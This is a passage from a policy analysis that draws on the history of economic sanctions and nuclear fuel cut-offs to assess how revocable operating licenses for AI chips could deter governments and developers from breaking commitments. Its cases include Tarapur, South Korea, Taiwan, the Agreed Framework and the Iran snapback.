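The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers both threatened and imposed sanctions. The first version covered 1971 to 2000, and a later one lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) used TIES to check which explanations of success hold up under different statistical assumptions. Threats of severe costs proved far more effective than milder ones, according to the summary in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid. That study argues that existing aid strengthens a threat of sanctions because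 the sender already supplies something it can withdraw, as is also true of a compute license.

The finding about severe threats counts against Schelling's advice to make small cuts, but doesn't refute it. Governments may make severe threats mainly when they care a lot about the dispute and are ready to follow through. In that case, part of the apparent effect of severity comes from a higher r, and a licensor that threatened a total cut-off over a skipped test would not gain the same credibility.

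TIES still leaves out the countries in Miller's argument that never started a program and so never received a specific threat. It can also miss threats diplomats made in private. The evidence for foresight is also mixed, since some tests on sanctions data find that senders and targets hardly react to each other's expected moves.

### When sanctions hurt the sender's own firms

A government can announce sanctions and then fail to enforce them. Bapat and Kwon (2015), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, explain that it might overlook some illegal sales to protect its own firms. If those firms stop selling to the target, foreign competitors can take their customers, and the firms may be weaker even after the sanctions end.

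In Bapat and Kwon's model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firms have a moderate share of the target's market. If the share is small, the target barely notices the loss. If it is very large, sanctions could hurt the target badly, but the sender's firms also have the most to lose, so their government is less willing to enforce the sanctions. Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications on the TIES data.

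The deterrence condition can reproduce this pattern. Suppose q is 0.8 and the licensee loses 100 from revocation if all its chips come from the licensor's firms, and proportionally less if only some do. In the middle column below, r is 1 minus the market share, so a licensor whose firms supply 90 percent of the chips revokes 10 percent of the time. In the last column, r falls half as fast as market share rises, as it might if chips were scarce and the firms could easily find other customers.

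| Licensor's share of the licensee's chips | Expected loss from violating, if sales are hard to replace | Expected loss from violating, if chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 70% | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 39.6 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between the columns matters for AI chips. When buyers elsewhere are waiting for every chip, a licensor that dominates a market can revoke licenses there and sell the chips to someone else. During a slump in AI spending, the same licensor might hesitate to give up its sales in that market, which would weaken the threat of revocation even if the licensee needed its chips as much as before.

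The middle column fits a licensee with a domestic chipmaker. If Nvidia left China, Huawei would gain experience and customers that Nvidia might never win back. In a country with no chipmaker of its own, Nvidia could return later and keep much of its market position, unless another foreign supplier had taken its place.

Bapat and Kwon also find that governments tend to impose sanctions only when conditions don't favor success. This is the selection effect again, since a target that can foresee sanctions succeeding has reason to give in before they start.

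An operating license would make it harder for a government to quietly neglect enforcement. To enforce an export ban, officials have to investigate thousands of sales, often through intermediaries, and they can do less than they promised without any public decision. With an operating license, even smuggled chips stop working unless someone signs a renewal, which leaves a record. The government may still sign, but it can't then claim that a smuggler deceived it.

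### Where the laboratory and the record part

The selection effect may also have operated among the Swedish students, because buyers chose which threats to defy. If they could tell a bluff from a serious threat, the five threats they defied were the weakest of the nine, and the sellers as a group were more resolute than the one-in-five result suggests. When a reviewer raised this objection, Ellingsen and Johannesson doubted that people could spot a bluff in a short written note, but agreed that only another experiment could settle this.

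Governments can judge a threat by much more than a note, including a rival's laws, its past decisions and the lobbying of its firms, so the threats they defy are more likely to be the weak ones. A record of one revocation after five detected violations would therefore not mean that r was 20 percent for the licensees that had complied.

The two kinds of evidence agree about threats. Some people and governments give in to a threat, and those who defy it are often right that it was weak or that they could bear the consequences. The evidence differs about promises. All ten students kept promises that nobody could enforce, whereas Carnegie's work on trade, described earlier, suggests that states avoid profitable investments for fear of political hold-up unless an institution such as the WTO restrains their partners. Those states may have been too suspicious, as may the sellers in Stockholm who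 refused to invest after seven other promises of 70 or 80. Nobody knows whether those seven buyers would have kept their word, because they never had the chance.

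## Case records: cutting off nuclear fuel

Since the 1950s, governments have promised to supply one another with reactor fuel for decades at a time, and some have withheld it to stop a customer from building nuclear weapons. These cases resemble compute licensing more than most sanctions do, because the customer has already built an expensive plant that depends on the supplier's deliveries.

Most nuclear power plants need enriched uranium, in which a specialized factory has raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. Operators replace part of the fuel every year or two. In the 1960s the United States was almost the only Western seller, and it required buyers to use the fuel peacefully and admit inspectors. If deliveries stop, a reactor runs until it has used up its loaded fuel and any reserve. That takes longer than a monthly operating license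 for chips would take to expire, but less time than chips already delivered take to wear out.

Suppliers worry most about enrichment and reprocessing. An enrichment plant can enrich uranium for bombs as well as for reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used fuel. Both also make a country less dependent on foreign fuel, so a buyer that wants them may be planning a weapon, protecting itself against a cut-off, or both.

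### Tarapur's only supplier

On August 8, 1963, India signed an agreement with the United States for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, that made the station almost completely dependent on American fuel. Under the agreement, published in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India would run it on nothing else. India could hold enough fuel to load the reactors fully, plus whatever both governments thought necessary to keep them running. India guaranteed not to use the fuel or equipment for weapons. If it broke the guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand its equipment and the nuclear material back.

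These terms kept A, the value of India's best alternative, very low for this one plant, since India could neither buy fuel elsewhere nor build up a large stockpile. But the agreement also gave India leverage. India recorded that it accepted controls on the equipment only because the station would run solely on American fuel. If the fuel stopped, India could argue that the controls should stop too.

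In May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied with hardly any safeguards. Canada cut off its nuclear assistance, and India then finished a Canadian-designed power reactor largely by itself. The Tarapur fuel was not used in the test, so India had not clearly broken the 1963 agreement.

The US Congress then changed the terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred fuel exports, after a grace period, to any country not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear sites. India refused. American legislators considered this a reasonable safety condition, but India saw it as a new demand from a supplier it could not replace, made 15 years after the contract was signed. Although the demand concerned weapons rather than trade, India was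 in the bargaining position that hold-up theory describes.

### Two votes in the Senate

India applied for two fuel shipments, in September 1978 and August 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, voted 5–0 against them, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). The league also wrote, incorrectly, that India would not allow inspections at the Tarapur station. An agreement with the IAEA, the international body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, had covered the station since January 1971 (*Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of India* and the United States). India refused inspections at its other sites.

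In a message to Congress on June 19, 1980, President Carter overruled the commission and authorized the export of 39,718 kilograms of uranium to India (Carter 1980, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). Congress could stop the shipment only if both chambers voted against it. The House did so by 298 to 98, but on September 24 the Senate supported the shipment by 48 to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

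If two senators had changed sides, Congress would have blocked the fuel. If the law had required both chambers to approve the shipment, the House vote alone would have blocked it. The politicians' willingness to punish India would have been the same under either rule, which supports the earlier argument that r, the chance of revocation, depends heavily on whether access continues or ends when decision-makers disagree.

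Secretary of State Edmund Muskie argued against revoking supply because the sale would keep relations with India cordial and preserve some influence over its nuclear policy, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. Other supporters of the sale thought Congress was punishing India for its ties to the Soviet Union. Senator John Glenn was concerned about the loss of reputation from failing to revoke, and replied that after such a sale it would be "practically impossible" to persuade other countries to accept safeguards.

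India thanked Carter and Muskie, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reported that India also dampened the administration's hopes for what renewed deliveries would achieve. The White House wanted inspections at every Indian nuclear site, but neither threatening to withhold the fuel nor supplying it secured them.

### France steps in

The 1980 vote did not settle the dispute over later deliveries. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. They amended the 1963 agreement, which had ruled out any other supplier, on November 30, according to United Nations treaty records. India kept its reactors running, inspectors kept their access to Tarapur, and Washington did not have to break either its contract or its own law.

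The United States had thus helped India find another supplier, which the original contract prohibited. France did not yet require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. It adopted that condition in the 1990s, but by then the original agreement was ending, and China and then Russia sold India fuel for Tarapur. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

India still depended on American equipment after it got new fuel. It urgently asked for reactor parts for the station in August 1983, according to U.S. *Senate Resolution 198* (1983). Similarly, a licensee that switches to another maker's chips could still depend on the old licensor for software, repairs or networking equipment.

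### A reserve for the life of the reactors

India negotiated very different terms a generation later. The US Congress passed a law in December 2006 letting the president exempt India from several export requirements, and the two governments announced an agreed text in July 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Congress approved the agreement in the fall of 2008.

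The 1963 agreement had restricted India's stockpile, but the United States now promised to support a strategic fuel reserve that would protect India's reactors from supply interruptions throughout their working lives. If deliveries failed, the two governments would bring together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and kept the others and its weapons program outside. It told the IAEA that reliable fuel from companies in several countries was an essential basis for accepting the inspections, and it reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if supplies stopped.

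The United States gave up leverage over fuel in return for more inspection. If India held five years' fuel, an American cut-off would hurt it only after five years, and only if every other supplier also refused to sell. Congress tried to limit this effect in the 2006 law by saying that the reserve should match reasonable operating needs, but the two governments could disagree about how many years that meant.

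The United States also kept its right to end the agreement. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, warned that Washington could again suspend fuel supplies, as it had in the mid-1970s, when Tarapur was left "high and dry". Dating the cutoff to the mid-1970s is too simple, since Carter was still authorizing deliveries in 1980. But the warning shows how some Indians remembered the episode, and why a promise of supply without a fuel reserve would have been hard to sell in New Delhi.

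### South Korea cancels a plant

South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) traces the American response through declassified documents. By the fall of 1974, American intelligence knew that Seoul was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called it a small research facility, but American officials calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

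The United States asked Seoul in August 1975 to cancel the reprocessing plant and threatened to withhold financing for a second American-built power reactor, Kori-2. Seoul refused in September and again in October. Its officials asked why Washington accepted a much larger one in Japan, and said that canceling would damage their credibility with France.

In *Korean Reprocessing*, a State Department memorandum of November 18, Habib and Lord (1975) proposed that the next step be to warn Seoul that the United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. Under their proposal, the United States would still honor existing contracts, including fuel for Kori-1 and Kori-2, allow some private nuclear trade to continue, and make no threats to the political and security relationship.

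The fuel was still at some risk. In July, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* had noted that cancellation would improve the chances of getting a license for Kori-1's fuel. American diplomats could therefore present a hostile Congress and a cautious regulator as dangers outside their control. Schelling advised making threats believable by giving up the freedom to back down, which an ambassador who cannot secure the votes in Congress does not have.

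Habib and Lord saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's refusal and believed Seoul expected Washington to give in. They also admitted that other suppliers reduced American leverage, since France was discussing reactor sales with Seoul.

Washington therefore had to make sure France and Canada didn't undercut it. Canada made its reactor sale conditional on South Korea joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and obtained a veto over reprocessing the used fuel. France agreed not to object to cancellation if its company recovered about $4 million in costs. American officials couldn't find an acceptable way to pay this, because Congress might see it as buying the French off. If the report of the French position was right, removing the main commercial obstacle to a deal affecting $249 million in credits required only about $4 million.

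On December 19, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the embassy in Seoul to get South Korea to cancel the French plant before discussing rewards in detail. He wanted to prevent Seoul from collecting promises while only postponing the plant. After the cancellation, the United States would consider helping South Korea make reactor fuel elements, a less sensitive process, according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). The State Department's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) reports that in January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister said the government had come a long way toward reversing its decision but still needed assurances about American help. Seoul dropped the plant that month, although parts of its weapons effort continued until 1978.

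The United States succeeded here, but the case isn't a clear test of cutting off fuel, because Washington threatened South Korea's plans to expand its nuclear industry while promising to keep supplying what it had already sold. For compute, this is closer to withholding an export license than withholding an operating license.

### Taiwan stops, repeatedly

Taiwan was even more exposed to American pressure. The documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) begin with a 1972 intelligence estimate that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb. Taiwan's Canadian research reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. In 1973, a visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation would be at risk unless Taiwan removed any doubt about its intentions. Taiwan's foreign minister replied that the government had dropped its plans for a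 reprocessing plant.

By the summer of 1976, American officials had evidence that Taiwan was again trying to acquire reprocessing technology. They protested, and in September Taiwan promised to end all involvement in reprocessing. In early 1977, inspectors found an opening in the research reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards did not cover. They found no material missing, but Washington demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, end work on fuel that could lead to weapons, and transfer its plutonium to the United States. By May, Taiwan had shut down the reactor, closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium, and ended a deal with a Dutch reprocessing firm.

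Another dispute followed in 1978 over suspected uranium enrichment. President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The last confrontation came in 1988, after the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, whom the CIA had recruited, disappeared with his family. American officials then found that Taiwan had a shielded room for handling radioactive material, in violation of earlier understandings. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Under US pressure, it dismantled the room and permanently shut the research reactor.

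Taiwan gave in each time the United States confronted it, so r × (V − A) must have been large. Yet it kept returning to forbidden or suspicious work. One explanation is that some scientists and officers expected to avoid detection or were acting without the leadership's full approval. A licensor facing such a licensee needs frequent inspections and informants as much as the power to revoke.

Burr's account records the 1973 warning about nuclear cooperation but no explicit threat in 1976 or 1977 to cut off reactor fuel. Important documents remain secret, so officials may have made one. The 1978 export law made such a threat easier, but by then Taiwan had accepted the most far-reaching demands.

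### Fuel or military protection?

South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for defense, so it is difficult to say how much nuclear leverage contributed to the result. Habib and Lord ruled out threatening the security relationship, but they also wanted to tell Seoul that canceling the plant was important for "sustaining our overall bilateral relationship". With American soldiers on its border, the South Korean government could easily have taken that as a warning that they might be withdrawn.

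According to Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, a 1978 CIA report concluded that President Park Chung-hee had canceled the plant to avoid friction in the alliance. The Korea Economic Institute attributes the cancellation to economic pressure together with South Korea's existing fear of abandonment. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* also treats the wider relationship with Washington as decisive. These accounts suggest that the nuclear credits alone might not have been enough.

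Threatening to withdraw protection also has a drawback that threatening to withdraw fuel does not, because an ally without protection has more reason to want a bomb. Suppose protection is worth 40 to the ally, and a bomb is worth 10 with protection and 30 without it. If the ally builds a bomb and loses its protection, it loses 40 but its bomb becomes worth 20 more, so the punishment leaves it only 20 worse off. Losing fuel worth 20 would hurt it as much without increasing its need for a bomb.

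The same problem could affect compute. A government that fears attack may value military AI more after its protector leaves. But the United States does not protect China, so an American licensor could use only the economic threat against its main rival.

### South Africa enriches its own

South Africa had no such protector and was already developing its own enrichment process, announced in 1970, when the United States stopped supplying it. From the mid-1970s, the United States withheld fuel for Safari-1, a research reactor it had supplied. After the 1978 law, it also refused to send fuel already under contract for two French-built power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town, because South Africa would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection.

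The refusals made both projects harder but did not stop them. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant produced fuel for Safari-1, and brokers helped the country buy enriched uranium in Europe for Koeberg, where the first reactor started in 1984. The pilot plant also produced the material for six nuclear bombs.

The enrichment program came first, so the fuel cut-off didn't cause it. But the cut-off added a civilian purpose to the program's military one, and inspectors could not enter the pilot plant. A state that builds its own chip factories after losing a license might likewise use the chips for both hospitals and prohibited training runs, with no foreign licensor able to check.

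South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending and the threat on its borders was receding. Its leaders had thought nuclear concessions would bring little relief while apartheid lasted, so fuel pressure explains little of their decision to disarm.

### The four cases compared

| | India | South Korea | Taiwan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Two running power reactors | One power reactor under construction | Research reactor running, power reactors under construction | Research reactor running, two power reactors under construction |
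| Alternative suppliers | None under the contract until France in 1982 | France and Canada, which cooperated with Washington | European firms, under American pressure not to sell | Own enrichment plant and European sellers |
| Reserve | Small, limited by treaty | Little or none, since no power reactor was running | Little for power reactors before start-up | Ample natural uranium, and enriched uranium bought before start-up |
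| Supplier's cost of acting | Worse relations and a possible loss of inspections | Lost reactor sales and friction with an ally | Friction with an ally, but better relations with Beijing | Lost sales, with little political cost because of apartheid |
| Was fuel cut off? | Delayed, then France took over | No | No documented cut-off of power-reactor fuel | Yes |
| Result | Kept its weapons program | Canceled the reprocessing plant | Stopped suspicious work several times | Built six bombs, later gave them up |

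The two governments that gave in had American protection and few willing suppliers, while the two that held out had no American protection and eventually had other sources of fuel. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of protection and supply. But India resisted the 1978 demand for four years before France agreed to supply fuel, so having no alternative supplier was not enough to make it comply, perhaps because Tarapur mattered much less to India than its freedom to build weapons.

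These cases are also famous disputes, chosen because governments argued over them and left records. As with Miller's evidence on sanctions, they leave out countries that feared losing American fuel and so never sought a reprocessing plant. The surviving records are mostly American. Burr notes that South Korean papers on Park's decision may not exist, so the evidence of his motives comes from interviews and the judgment of foreign intelligence officers.

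### Insurance for buyers who comply

Fuel assurances are promises that a country will still get fuel if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The best-known is an IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It can hold 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered the first $50 million, and several governments provided the rest of the $150 million budget.

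A country can buy from the bank only if its normal supply has failed and it cannot obtain fuel elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force and no unresolved compliance problem with the IAEA. India could not have used such a bank during the Tarapur dispute, and neither could South Africa. The bank provides uranium rather than finished fuel, so a buyer still needs a company to make it into fuel elements that fit its reactor.

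An assurance's conditions determine whether it weakens the threat of revocation. In the earlier data-center example, V was 15, A was 4 and a violation was worth 3. If q × r is 0.5 and w, the chance that a compliant licensee loses access anyway, is 0.3, then the expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 0.7 × 11, or 3.85. That is more than the violation is worth, so the threat deters it.

If the licensee protects itself with a private stockpile that raises A to 10, the expected loss from cheating drops to 1.75 and the threat no longer deters it. If it relies instead on a bank that rescues two-thirds of wrongly cut-off licensees and never helps violators, w falls to 0.1 and the expected loss rises to 4.95. A conditional reserve can therefore make dependence more acceptable and the threat stronger, as long as buyers trust it enough not to build their own stockpiles.

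That trust is hard to measure. No country drew on the bank in the first five years after its uranium arrived, which could mean that it reassured buyers or that the ordinary market worked. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to enrich or reprocess, but then spread its fuel purchases among six companies. Having several sellers seems to have mattered more to it than an emergency reserve. Cleary, who reviewed the cases of Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, is pessimistic about how far American offers and pressure can dissuade countries from making their own fuel.

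Some developing countries objected to early proposals because they feared losing their right to enrich uranium. The IAEA bank doesn't require them to give up that right. This made the bank easier to accept, but it also lets a country rely on the bank while building an enrichment plant that would eventually make it independent of foreign suppliers.

A supply assurance also limits the grounds on which a licensor can punish a buyer. South Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1975, and its French plant would have been open to international inspectors. One State Department bureau questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member over such a plant. If the United States had cut off fuel, a fuel bank with today's rules might have had to supply South Korea. Such rules protect buyers from suppliers who exploit their dependence, but a licensor would lose leverage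 over dangerous activities that the treaty had not yet banned.

### From uranium to chips

A compute bank could use the same conditions, but it could not just store chips, because a chip from 2026 would be far behind the frontier by 2030, whereas enriched uranium remains usable for decades. A better version would give compliant licensees a right to rent current chips from several data centers if their own licensor cut them off. The bank would have to limit what they ran there, because otherwise a licensee, rightly or wrongly accused, could finish a prohibited training run during the dispute.

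Revoking a compute license could do more than withholding fuel from Tarapur did. India made its bomb material in another reactor, so cutting off Tarapur's fuel could only punish India. A developer may use its licensed chips to break its commitment, in which case switching them off can interrupt the violation.

The nuclear cases also moved slowly. Two years passed between India's first disputed application and the Senate vote, and more than a year passed between the first American intelligence on South Korea's program and South Korea's decision to cancel the plant. Both delays were tolerable because weapons programs took many years. By contrast, in Gan's example, the response window under an AI pause starts at 12 months and falls below six within two years.

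Trained models may also be harder to recover than used reactor fuel. Used fuel contains plutonium, so the 1963 agreement required India to account for it and let the United States demand its return after a violation. Inspectors can count used fuel rods and watch them leave, but a developer can return or delete one copy of a trained model while keeping another on a few portable drives.

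## Case records: deals delivered in stages

Because a reactor needs regular refueling, its fuel supplier has repeated chances to stop deliveries. Negotiators can create similar chances by dividing a deal into installments, each matched by a step from the other side. Neither side then has to trust the other with more than one step at a time.

Suppose a licensor and a licensee divide an agreement into ten stages. At each stage, the licensor delivers chips that cost it 2 and are worth 3 to the licensee. The licensee then takes a safety measure, such as opening a data center to inspectors, that costs it 2 and is worth 3 to the licensor. Each side gains 1 per stage, or 10 in all. Delivering in stages reduces the licensor's risk to 2, from the 20 it would risk by delivering all the chips at once, because it can stop as soon as the licensee fails to do its part.

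The threat to stop deliveries works as long as enough stages remain. A licensee that skips the safety measure at stage five saves 2 but loses the 5 it would have gained from the remaining stages. At stage ten, the last, it has no later deliveries to lose, so it takes the chips and skips the measure. The licensor foresees this and withholds the last chips, which makes stage nine the last. The same reasoning then eliminates stage nine and each stage before it, as in the chain-store paradox.

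Smaller installments can help with hold-up, but they do not remove this problem, because somebody can always gain by cheating on the last one. A benefit that continues after the final delivery can remove it. If a compliant licensee receives a benefit in every later round, a licensee that cheats at stage ten loses the equivalent of nine rounds of that benefit at δ = 0.9, so a benefit of just over 0.22 per round outweighs the 2 it would save by cheating. The licensor must also want to keep providing the benefit, so a profitable sale is more dependable than a gift.

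### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed a staged deal, the Agreed Framework, on October 21, 1994. North Korea had a small working reactor and a partly built reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and was building two larger reactors, all of which could help it make plutonium for bombs. It agreed to freeze this program in return for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. Until the first light-water reactor was finished, it would also receive heavy fuel oil, at 500,000 tons a year from 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

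Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* and Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America* set out the main steps, which went roughly in this order:

| Stage | North Korea | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freezes its plants under the eyes of IAEA inspectors | Starts oil deliveries and arranges the reactors |
| 2 | Keeps the freeze | Builds much of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts |
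| 3 | Lets inspectors account for all its nuclear material | Delivers the key nuclear parts |
| 4 | Gives up its spent fuel and dismantles the frozen plants | Finishes both reactors |

The order of the stages protected both sides fairly well. North Korea could restart its plants if the oil stopped, and it would have had little use for a reactor building without the nuclear parts. The finished reactors would also have needed enriched fuel from abroad, so the suppliers would have kept some leverage after the last stage.

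Stage two was the weak point, and it went on for years. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium called KEDO in March 1995 to build the reactors, and the European Union later joined its board. KEDO did not sign the main construction contract until 1999. Excavation for the reactor buildings began in September 2001, and workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. The first reactor was due in 2003, but by then it could not have been running before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea caused some of the delay. In 1996, for example, one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea while landing spies, and work on the project stalled for months.

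Delay weakens a staged deal even if everyone still intends to deliver. At δ = 0.9 a year, a reactor that arrives five years late is worth 41 percent less to the buyer, so the buyer has that much less to lose by cheating. The oil partly made up for this, because it was to continue until the first reactor was ready.

North Korea also had to worry about who would be in office when the reactors were due. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim energy. But his term would end in January 2001 at the latest, and the deal depended on money from a Congress that had not approved it as a treaty.

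### The breakdown in 2002

PBS (2003) reported that in October 2002, the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment project. North Korea denied having admitted this. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. On December 12, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of the month, and on January 10, 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

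KEDO withdrew the reactors much more slowly than the oil. It first cut construction to a minimum, a policy that Brookings (2006) calls an "invisible slowdown". It then suspended the project for a year from December 1, 2003 (KEDO, 2003), and later for a second year. On May 31, 2006, it ended the project, citing North Korea's continued failure to carry out its side of the agreement. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

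The United States had pushed to end the project, but South Korea and Japan had paid for most of the construction, which had cost about $1.5 billion. Fox News reported that they were writing off their losses. Revoking a license costs the licensor less when its partners have paid for the benefit, but those partners have reason to resist.

The United States and North Korea each say the other broke the Agreed Framework first. The American argument relies on a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced both reprocessing and enrichment. North Korea promised in the Agreed Framework to carry out that declaration, so by this argument a secret enrichment program broke the deal, even though the freeze covered only the plutonium plants.

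North Korea pointed to delays to the reactors and to American threats. Under the agreement, the United States was to give assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. But according to the Arms Control Association, a leaked American policy review from January 2002 listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. The two governments also disagreed about the timing of inspections. These were due before the key nuclear parts arrived, but the United States wanted North Korea to start cooperating earlier, because accounting for all its past plutonium could take years.

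Both accounts are partly right. North Korea showed American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010, so it did pursue enrichment, but the plant doesn't show how far the work had gone by 2002. The reactors were years late well before the October accusation, but 2003 had been a target, not a firm deadline. No court or panel could decide which failure was the first breach, so each side could describe its own failure as a response to the other's.

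The deal still stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, as inspectors confirmed, and the two larger reactors deteriorated so badly that North Korea never finished them. But North Korea restarted the small reactor within months of the oil cutoff. It also still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, because the deal did not require it to give them up until the last stages. Cutting off the oil punished North Korea for a suspected uranium program but also ended the freeze on plutonium, which was the quicker route to a bomb.

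### Russia's fuel for Bushehr

Russia's deal with Iran over the Bushehr power reactor provided a continuing benefit, a stage the Agreed Framework never reached. Under an agreement signed in February 2005, Russia would supply the reactor's fuel for about ten years, and Iran would return the spent fuel. Iran would get electricity without keeping a growing store of plutonium, and Russia would earn money from each new load of fuel.

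The first fuel was due around March 2007, but Russia held it back, saying Iran had fallen behind on payments for the plant. Iran denied this. Western diplomats and Iranian officials suspected that Moscow was really pressing Iran to obey a UN demand to stop enriching uranium. If so, the commercial excuse made it harder for Iran to know what would start deliveries. The fuel began to arrive in December 2007, and the reactor first supplied electricity in September 2011.

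Iran kept enriching uranium. Its officials cited the delay as a reason for Iran to make its own fuel, which is the response theory predicts from a buyer that fears hold-up. Russia also had reasons not to press too hard, since it had a large contract to finish and hoped to build more reactors.

The arrangement worked much better for Bushehr itself. The IAEA has inspected the reactor regularly and reported no diversion of its fuel. Even after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States exempted the existing reactor from some of its sanctions, and it renewed those waivers in August 2022 (United Nations, 2022). But as at Tarapur, dependence on foreign fuel at one plant did little to restrain work elsewhere. Bushehr's fuel needs to be enriched to less than 5 percent, but AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium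 enriched to as much as 60 percent.

### How snapback reversed the veto

In the 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Western negotiators expected that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring UN sanctions back after a violation. So they wrote the "snapback" clause into Security Council Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, describe the procedure:

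1. Any participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

A veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. The sanctions would also return if the resolution got too few votes. This is the automatic expiry discussed earlier, except that the sanctions relief had no fixed term and lapsed only after a complaint.

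The clause did not settle who still counted as a participant. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had a permanent right to do this because the resolution named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed. A treaty that lets several states block a license renewal would likewise have to specify whether a state keeps that power after it leaves.

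### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on August 28, 2025. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with the IAEA again, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Britain said Iran had failed to do so, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

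On September 19, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. If the Council had voted on reimposing sanctions instead, as it usually would, nine votes would have been just enough, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on September 28.

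The timing reflected a last-round problem for the licensors. The snapback power was due to expire on October 18, 2025, and using it took 30 days, so the Europeans had to begin by about September 18. If Iran held out until the deadline, the threat would disappear.

The Europeans' threat was also weaker than it looked, because Iran had already lost much of the deal's benefit. After leaving the deal, the United States restored its own sanctions, which hurt Iran's oil sales and banking more than the UN measures did. China's delegate told the Council that this had left Iran "no choice" but to reduce its compliance. France's delegate stressed that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal since 2019. If full relief had been worth 50 to Iran and American sanctions had taken away 40, the Europeans could threaten only the remaining 10, even if they were certain to follow through.

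Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, during talks between Washington and Tehran. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi later cited the attack as a reason not to trust the Americans in negotiations, according to the United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*. Iran thus had little reason to expect that compliance would protect it, so w in the deterrence condition was high.

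### Sanctions without monitors

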